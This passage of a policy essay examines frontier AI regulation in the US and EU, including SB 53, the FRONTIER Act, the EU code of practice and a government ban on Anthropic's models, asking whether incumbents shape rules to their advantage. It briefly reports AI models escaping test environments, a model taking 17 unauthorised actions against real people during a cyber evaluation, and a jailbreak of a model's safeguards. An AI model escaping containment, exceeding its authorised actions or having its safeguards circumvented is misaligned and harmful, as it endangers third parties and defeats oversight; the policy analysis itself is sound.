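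The computing threshold is easier to avoid. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and accept a slightly weaker model. It would avoid few obligations in California, where the basic duties are light, but a developer just below the EU's threshold would gain more by stopping.

A fixed computing threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million and the price halves every two years, the same run will cost $25 million in four years. SB 1047 addressed this by also requiring that training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 has no cost test, but it requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, after considering the views of academics, industry and the open-source community.

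The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) instead has a Commerce Department official review the thresholds at least every two years. The official can raise them but not lower them, so companies could keep lobbying to narrow the bill's coverage after it became law. A higher threshold for the top tier would spare the companies just inside it and leave the largest ones covered, so in this respect the lobbying might favour the smaller incumbents. However, the official must keep covering every developer that presents a catastrophic risk.

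### Models that anyone can download

Rules that look neutral can fall more heavily on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that offers its model only through its own website can withdraw it or add safeguards later, but the developer of an open-weight model can't take back the copies that other people already have.

SB 1047 worried open-weight developers for this reason. Legislators had to limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. In August 2024 they added a rule that a company adapting someone else's model would take on a developer's duties only if it spent at least $10 million doing so.

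SB 53 has no shutdown duty and treats publishing the weights like any other release. It also appears not to cover a start-up that adapts an open model, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required computing power, and the start-up has used only a small part of it.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear on this point. It covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model, and counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning towards the threshold. A court could read this to mean that a start-up becomes a frontier developer by lightly adapting a very large open model. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a few added words would fix it, but volunteers who publish adapted models are unlikely to have a lawyer in Washington to suggest the change.

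The bill also counts releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report. If the Commerce Department suspended a model, the order would extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It is uncertain whether the order would bind an unrelated start-up that had downloaded the model a month earlier.

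The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from supplying certain technical documentation. The exemption ends when a model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers therefore lose the exemption just as their models become good enough to compete with those of the leading companies.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Anthropic publicly requested changes to SB 1047, so its requests are easy to compare with the changes that followed. In a July 2024 letter, it objected to a new state agency for frontier models and to the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. In August, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped the agency, narrowed that power, and credited Anthropic with some of the changes. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

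These changes reduced the burden on every covered developer. They gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over a challenger, which would have had to answer to the same agency with fewer lawyers. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

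SB 53 followed in 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 the stricter version. SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, no shutdown duty and no compulsory audit. A developer only has to describe in its framework how it uses outside evaluators. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, but SB 53 kept the computing threshold and exempted low-revenue developers from most of the duties.

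A Senate analysis from the California Legislature (2025) lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53. It dates the last major amendments to 5 September 2025. In those amendments, legislators removed a planned requirement for outside audits, which technology companies had opposed in other bills, and distinguished between developers with revenue above and below $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later.

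The audit change probably saved the large developers money. The revenue test helped smaller developers, which made it harder for the leaders to use the law to keep them out. If Anthropic influenced the revenue test, as Amodei's later remarks suggest, that supports his claim that the company tries to protect smaller competitors.

In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government, but SB 53 allows something similar only for incident reports. For those reports, a developer may follow a federal standard instead if the state has found it at least roughly as strict. This clause would save trouble for companies of any size, but mainly for those that already deal with federal agencies.

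### How New York weakened the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher law in June 2025. This version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

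Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to pass her amendments the following year. The amended law copies much of SB 53. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaces the $100 million spending test with SB 53's $500 million revenue test. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new office to oversee developers.

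This is good evidence that lobbying weakened the law, since the text changed in the direction the companies wanted soon after they asked. But it does little to show that they wanted a barrier to entry, because the amended law places much lighter duties on a laboratory with no revenue than on Google. The first version would have given both the same duties if the laboratory had spent $150 million on training.

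California and New York fit a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. One would expect this if companies mainly prefer weak rules to strong ones. It could also mean that legislators were cautious about a new technology and copied the only safety practices anyone had tried.

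### How the FRONTIER Act changed before its introduction

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June 2026 discussion draft, which would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that many in the industry favoured preemption. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, says it would have overridden a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data.

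The bill introduced in July has a narrower preemption clause, but the clause has no time limit. It would bar states from imposing their own disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers only where those requirements concern catastrophic risk, so California's training-data law would probably survive.

Two outside groups had asked for something like this. LawAI, a legal research institute, had called the June draft the best attempt so far but wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Anthropic (2026), in its June framework, wanted preemption limited to specific functions such as catastrophic-risk testing and reporting. Conservatives and Democrats in Congress also disliked broad preemption, so Anthropic's influence alone doesn't explain the change. The change also went against what much of the industry wanted.

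The preemption clause helps even developers that have no duties under the bill's other sections, because it protects anyone who trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. A state worried about a smaller but dangerous biological model could not require its developer to publish a risk assessment, and the federal law would not require one either. In this respect, small developers would be better off than large ones.

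The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal because preemption could take effect before anyone had developed the evaluation methods and certified assessors meant to replace state rules. The FRONTIER Act has a similar timing problem. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the largest would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first one being licensed. Every developer covered by SB 53 might have lighter duties in the meantime. However, the clause applies to laws that impose "new" obligations, so a court might decide that it does not preempt existing state laws.

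### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions. The draft can be compared both with the FRONTIER Act and with what Anthropic had proposed in public four months earlier:

| | Anthropic's June proposal | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
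|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No financial ties to the developer; government sets standards | Top-tier developers hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators register and certify themselves; the developer may pay them |
| Blocking a model | Government can block or deter dangerous releases, with safeguards | Commerce can issue an order first, and courts review it later | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
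| State laws | Preemption only by a federal law at least as strong, and only for specific functions | Preempts state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Similar, but also stops states from suspending a model over such risks |

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the June framework's proposal to rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient one. The October draft had no such protection. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome checks at the lowest price.

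Critics' objection that the developer would pay its evaluator under Anthropic's draft is weaker, because the FRONTIER Act also lets a developer pay for its yearly compliance audit, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Act doesn't require a licence for that auditor, only for the separate verifiers of top-tier companies. But for these companies, the Act differs greatly from Anthropic's draft, because an official can refuse or revoke a verifier's licence.

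The drafts differ most on blocking a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can suspend a model after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, without warning the developer first if the danger is too urgent. The first order lasts at most 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. A court generally can't review the first order until a final one follows, and can overturn a final order only if it is unlawful or unreasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, a court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

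Some critics also thought the draft's definition of danger was too narrow, because it required a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures for its emergency orders, and both texts' figures come from California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a developer must assess and report. Because the two federal texts also use the figures to limit when the government may act, a threshold that is reasonable for assessment and reporting may be too high for government intervention.

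Critics thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in other places. Hashim praises its security requirements and its provisions on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. These stronger parts could also raise competitors' costs, because a challenger that has just reached the frontier may lack the protections against model theft that an established developer already has. But stolen frontier models are dangerous whoever trained them, so the added cost is a poor reason to leave out the security requirements.

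*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to know what the June proposal would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He said Anthropic would revise the preemption clause to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard to blocking because the power is open to abuse, but agreed that the standard can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Anthropic was also willing to reconsider the risk threshold.

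Cimino compared the blocking procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without notifying the employer, so they can stop the danger before arguing the case. Mowshowitz added that the government had already done this informally to Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be better.

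EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December Amodei admitted mistakes in the process and said that he hadn't read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task. The draft is therefore a less reliable guide to what he personally wants, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff were willing to offer Congress.

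Much of the draft is what a company would write if it wanted weaker rules, or feared officials who had already restricted one of its models. The draft fits less well with a wish by Anthropic to keep competitors out. A company with that aim would probably prefer expensive, licensed evaluators, which challengers would find harder to afford, to cheap ones that certify themselves. Court orders would also protect every frontier developer, not just Anthropic. Hashim favours fear of officials as the explanation, and sees in the draft a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". The FRONTIER Act also offers some protection from such officials, because it would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

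### What market data could add

The texts show who has which duties, and the drafts show who gained when the wording changed. How officials enforce a rule and how customers and investors react to it also affect whether it gives the leading developers an advantage in practice. For example, a small developer might lose an investor who expected it to cross a rule's threshold soon.

SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so it is too early to measure such effects. One promising test would use the gap between the American and European thresholds. A developer whose largest model took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train faces the EU's strictest duties but none of California's. Researchers could check whether such developers release their models in Europe later than in the United States, or never release them there, and whether their delays are longer than Google's or OpenAI's. They would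 have to allow for Europe's privacy law, which can also delay a release.

Researchers could also check whether developers stop training just short of 10²⁵ operations, as French firms stop hiring just short of 50 employees. If many challengers stop there, the rule is probably holding some of them back. If they train past the threshold without slowing down, complying probably costs too little to matter much, even for a company with $50 million in revenue.

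## Cases in which AI developers took part in the drafting

Between 2024 and 2026, officials in Brussels and Washington let the leading AI developers take part in drafting three sets of voluntary rules for their models. The developers learned things that their competitors didn't, and in at least one case officials softened a rule after industry leaders objected. There is little sign that the developers added anything to hold competitors back. In a fourth case, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for more than two weeks, although the company had tested one model's safeguards with government experts before release.

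### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act leaves open how developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce risks, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. A developer that signs and follows the code has an accepted way of showing that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses to sign has to show this another way.

Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the EU AI Code of Practice in September 2024. According to Euronews (2025), some 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes four working groups that drew on industry, universities and civil society. Three of the groups dealt only with models that pose a systemic risk, so much of the work concerned just a few companies.

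Those companies also had their own meetings. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions "provider workshops" as a source of feedback, alongside a survey and the working groups. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI as the companies with privileged access. It adds that civil society groups could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform.

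Separate workshops for developers can give the drafters useful technical advice, but the developers who attend have little reason to dispute a claim that a duty is too expensive.

Meta, at least, wanted a much lighter code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June 2025, shortly before the code was due, that the Commission had again given a few leading American companies privileged access.

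The European Commission presented the companies' involvement as a strength. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* stresses that independent experts prepared the text with many kinds of stakeholder. Both statements could be true even if some stakeholders had far better access than others.

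The final code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency chapter gives developers a standard form for documenting their models. The copyright chapter contains five measures, including one to respect website owners' objections when collecting data, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and names four dangers that their developers must always assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The second draft had also included large-scale discrimination, but in the third draft the experts moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider.

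By 30 July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code of practice, according to a working-group participant's page, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had access to the drafters but refused to sign, so it evidently didn't get a code it could accept.

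The companies' requests fit the weak-rules explanation best. The Act had already fixed the threshold for the strictest duties, so nobody could use the code to extend those duties to more challengers. A small developer above the threshold would also benefit if a compulsory risk assessment were dropped, and probably more than Google would, since it has fewer people to do the work. Mistral, a French challenger, was among the signatories. The incumbents may still have gained something if the experts modelled the remaining duties on the safety policies those companies already had.

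### The White House review of new models

In spring 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because it feared that hackers would use the model to find software flaws. The White House then drafted an executive order on reviewing such models before release. It showed the draft to people from the industry on 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign the order.

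The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry concern that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice and slow American companies down. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made similar calls. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor.

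Musk and Zuckerberg opposed the review and OpenAI supported it, which is odd if each was thinking only of the next few months. The review would have delayed the models with the strongest cyber abilities, which mostly belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk and Zuckerberg were trying to catch up with those companies, so a delay might have helped them. They may have expected that their own models would soon be subject to the review, or objected to regulation on principle. OpenAI may have preferred a predictable procedure to unpredictable demands from officials.

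President Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The May draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its release to selected outside partners. The final order cut the maximum to 30 days. Some in the industry had asked for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change a minor win for the industry and thought the two texts were otherwise substantially the same.

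The order lets a developer ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of important infrastructure, who can use the model early to find and fix weaknesses. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence.

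Shortening the review wasn't necessarily a favour to the companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that developers released six models in one three-month period, and doubt that the government's testing centre could have handled so many 90-day reviews at once. They still supported the May draft, which they considered about as mild as a serious response could be.

### A rulebook that only some companies have seen

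The order required agencies to work out the details of the framework with AI developers by 1 August. The agencies finished on time, and on 4 August the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and several others. The order's wording suggested that the companies would help write the framework, but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before that meeting. They may have influenced the framework in earlier conversations, but they probably didn't edit the text line by line.

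Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from these conversations. At the briefing, officials also said they would not publish the framework. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies that hadn't attended would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it.

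Everything known about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but that a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and even their own employees may have limited access to it during the review. Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the policy wouldn't apply to open-weight models.

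This exemption lets developers of open models release a model without waiting 30 days, which is useful to a company that is trying to catch up. But some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models if the government has reviewed only those.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which ranged from the progressive Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accept that officials may need to withhold parts of the framework for security reasons, but argue that sharing it only with the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) also presents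 the secrecy as a benefit to the big developers.

The groups are right that secrecy favours the companies at the briefing, but most small developers don't have a model capable enough to need the review. Those that expect to reach the frontier soon have the most to lose, because they have to plan a release without knowing whether it will need a review, what to submit or how long to allow.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued for it on 1 September, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list of withheld records, which includes the seven-page framework itself.

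Another 28 records are messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, that name the trusted partners allowed to use a model early. The government withheld them partly because, it said, the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. If the developers supplied those lists, they had considerable influence over who got early access. A hospital or security company that already bought from a leading developer would then have had a better chance of being listed than one that bought from a start-up. That would give customers a reason to stay with leading developers, although early access is meant to help organisations fix their weaknesses before attackers find them.

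Fear of stronger rules explains the calls against the May draft reasonably well. Nothing known about the framework suggests that the companies asked officials to keep it from competitors. The government may have had its own reasons for secrecy, since hackers could benefit from knowing how it tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But it could probably have published the procedure and kept the tests classified. The secrecy puts smaller developers at a disadvantage regardless of who wanted it.

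### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a short agreement with President Trump. The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. Microsoft, which the White House had invited to the signing ceremony in May, did not sign, and neither did Amazon or any start-up.

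*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. The developer monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and then an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards.

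The accord creates no new legal duties. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. On 3 December the government's AI task force and the six companies agreed on dates for four of the accord's goals. Each company must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there are no penalties for missing the date.

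The board reviews and the standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies will therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. This can make sense, because an auditor can start by studying how a company works, but a company could also choose an auditor whose preferred standard it already meets.

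No earlier draft of the accord is public, so it is hard to tell who asked for what. Amodei had spent September calling for binding rules and a narrow antitrust waiver, and the accord contains neither. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks, who had opposed an approval process, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The outcome was closer to what Sacks wanted, so at least one signatory probably settled for less than it asked for.

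For companies that oppose binding rules, the accord is a less burdensome alternative to the FRONTIER Act. Several also had reason to show that they were taking action, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. The companies could also point to the president's approval. Similar motives would explain why he wanted the accord, since it let him show action on safety without asking Congress for a law.

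The six companies may also have signed partly because officials pressured them. A company that refused would have stood out, and several of the six depend on the government for contracts, chip export approvals or permission to sell their models abroad. But any concessions officials extracted were rather small, since hiring an auditor costs a company like Google almost nothing relative to its revenue, and most of the six already had safety teams.

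The accord places no burden on challengers for now, but according to its text, the measures might one day become laws or regulations. Congress would then have a ready-made standard, written at meetings that only six companies have agreed to hold. A start-up with three directors might struggle to form an independent board committee, and would have had no chance to suggest an alternative. Small developers therefore have good reason to want to join these meetings while the standards are still voluntary.

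### The restriction on Fable 5

Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

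The letter didn't specify the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the company, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

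The legal basis for the ban looked weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a rule that lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a provision on military intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality. Export law covers showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but a person who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that they have received the technology.

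The government had an argument for the order, since a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic itself had often warned about distillation. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

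Protect Democracy (2026) reports that undisclosed trusted partners got access before the government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access for its other customers the next day, as a notice quoted by Willison (2026) said it would.

### Security policy or pressure on Anthropic

The restriction came after months of conflict. Anthropic had refused to loosen its limits on military use of its models. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which led to several lawsuits. Meanwhile, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others signed agreements with the Pentagon.

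That earlier dispute looks a good deal like rent extraction, because officials wanted a concession from a company and harmed it when it refused. The Pentagon is also a customer, and any customer may decline to buy a product that comes with unwelcome conditions. But a supply chain label does more than end one contract, because it also discourages the military's other suppliers from dealing with the company. Unlike in McChesney's typical case, though, the concession would have given officials a more useful military tool, not money for themselves or their party's campaign fund.

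Nobody has shown that officials demanded anything in return for lifting the ban on Fable 5. For the restrictions on Nvidia's chips, by contrast, the president publicly named a price of 25 percent of revenue. Anthropic might have made a private concession, such as letting officials approve its early customers. The timing allows for this, since the government's withheld messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five days before it lifted the ban. But the list of withheld messages doesn't show which company received which message, and the June order had already provided for trusted partners.

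There were real security reasons to worry about these models. In July, after the ban had ended, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities with internet access and some safeguards turned off. The model took 17 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to Nolan, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. An official who had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards might reasonably have wanted to stop access first and investigate later.

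A security motive does less to explain why only Anthropic received such an order. If the dangerous ability was also available from GPT-5.5, switching off Fable didn't stop anyone from getting it. This argument relies on Anthropic's own assessment, and officials may have known something they didn't tell the company. The ban was also an awkward way to stop hackers, because American hackers could still use the model until Anthropic shut it off for everyone.

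Most likely, both motives contributed. Officials had a plausible security concern, and they may have acted more harshly because the company was already in conflict with the government. The department's correspondence with Anthropic between 12 and 30 June would help to settle this, as would any complaints it received about jailbreaks of other companies' models. If the department received similar complaints about OpenAI's models and did nothing, the case for a political motive would be much stronger.

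Even a ban with an honest motive shows a company how much money officials can cost it. Suppose the ban cost a developer $20 million a day in sales, an invented figure. Over the 18 days from 12 to 30 June, the developer would lose $360 million, 180 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying that quarter. A company that saw a 10 percent chance of another such ban would be willing to pay up to $36 million to prevent it. That incentive helps explain the court requirement in Anthropic's October draft.

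The ban also shows that a government decision can give some frontier developers an advantage over another. For 18 days, Anthropic's competitors could offer their newest models to customers who had lost access to Fable. No evidence has emerged that any of them asked for the ban.

### Advantages in information and advantages in the rule

| Case | What insiders learned or could do earlier | What changed in the rule |
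|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developers could argue their case to the drafters in separate workshops | Lighter risk assessment for every covered developer |
| White House review | Briefed companies know the procedure, and their customers may get models early | Review cut from 90 days to 30, for any developer that takes part |
| Accord | Six companies will discuss the first standards among themselves | No duties for anyone else, unless the standards become law |
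| Fable 5 ban | Anthropic had no warning, and competitors gained 18 days | The order named one company |

An advantage in the rule is visible in its text, as a duty that costs a challenger more than an incumbent. An advantage in information requires different evidence, because it can exist even if the rule treats everyone alike.

Suppose two developers each finish a closed model on 1 September, and a large bank buys only models that have passed through a government review, which takes 30 days. The developer that attended the August briefing submits its model at once and can sell to the bank on 1 October. The other spends six weeks finding out whom to contact and what to send, so it can't sell until mid-November. By then the bank may have signed with the first developer.

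Publishing the rule would remove most of this advantage. The EU published its drafts, so small companies in Europe could at least read the same text as large ones. The White House has kept seven pages secret for four months, during which several companies have released new models. On this point the American process was worse for challengers than the European one, although the European rules are harder on small developers.

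Incumbents can keep an information advantage longer when the information is about people. A company that has met the same officials ten times knows whom to call when a review stalls. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks evidently had this kind of knowledge in May. Such a call costs almost nothing, and lobbying filings don't have to name executives who lobby only occasionally.

### What would have happened without the companies

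It is unusually easy to see how the June order would have differed without the phone calls, because the White House cancelled the signing of the May draft only about three hours beforehand. The president would probably have signed a voluntary review of up to 90 days on 21 May. The calls therefore seem to have delayed the order by 12 days and helped cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30. The cut may have had other causes, since officials had time to reconsider whether they could handle such long reviews.

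In Europe, the AI Act's duties would have applied with or without a code, and the Commission could have written detailed rules itself if the experts had failed to finish it. So the companies could influence how developers should comply, but they couldn't remove the duty to do so. A code written without them would probably have kept more compulsory risk assessments, but it might also have contained more tests that don't work, and fewer companies might have signed it. If the Commission released the records of the provider workshops, researchers could check which changes between the public drafts followed requests made there.

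The accord couldn't have existed without the companies, because it consists only of their promises. The president opposed new safety rules, so the likely alternative in September 2026 was no federal commitment. The accord would still have harmed the public if it made Congress less willing to pass a binding law. Nobody can measure this effect yet, but one sign would be legislators citing the accord as a reason to drop the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers.

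Anthropic had no part in the decision to restrict Fable 5, so the case shows what can happen when officials act without a developer's help. The officials chose an ill-suited legal tool, and their ban covered Anthropic's own staff. If they had spoken briefly with the company's engineers, they might have narrowed the order, or dropped it even if it was justified. Their letter to Anthropic also contained no finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would require for an emergency suspension.

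## Safeguards against giving the invited companies an advantage

Regulators can't write sensible rules for frontier AI without learning things that only the developers know, and developers can use that dependence to shape the rules. Most proposed safeguards either let someone else check what the companies tell officials or make officials less dependent on the companies. The best evidence, from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, supports not letting companies choose or pay their own evaluators. In 2025 the philosopher Thomas Metcalf reviewed possible remedies for AI, but nobody has properly tested most of them on AI companies.

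Regulators can study other technologies more easily than frontier AI. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a regulator can buy a car and crash it, and that patent applicants must explain how their inventions work. Frontier models, by contrast, cost too much for universities to reproduce, and the engineers who understand them best have promised to keep their employers' secrets. Excluding the companies from rulemaking would therefore lead to worse rules.

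### What would prove capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets demanding tests for proving that an industry turned a rule away from the public interest. A critic must define the public interest precisely enough for others to dispute it, and show that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it. New York's RAISE Act changed in the direction companies wanted soon after they asked, but a critic would still have to show that the public needed the stricter version.

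Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the rule than without it, from capture so bad that the government should scrap or replace the rule. Safeguards can repair a weakly captured rule, but they would probably have done little to fix the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

### Published drafts and a register of models

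The cheapest safeguard is to publish every draft of a rule, with a record of everyone who contacted the officials writing it and what each requested. Competitors can then object before a clause takes effect, and researchers can apply Carpenter and Moss's tests. Publicity may also reduce influence directly, since Yackee found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention.

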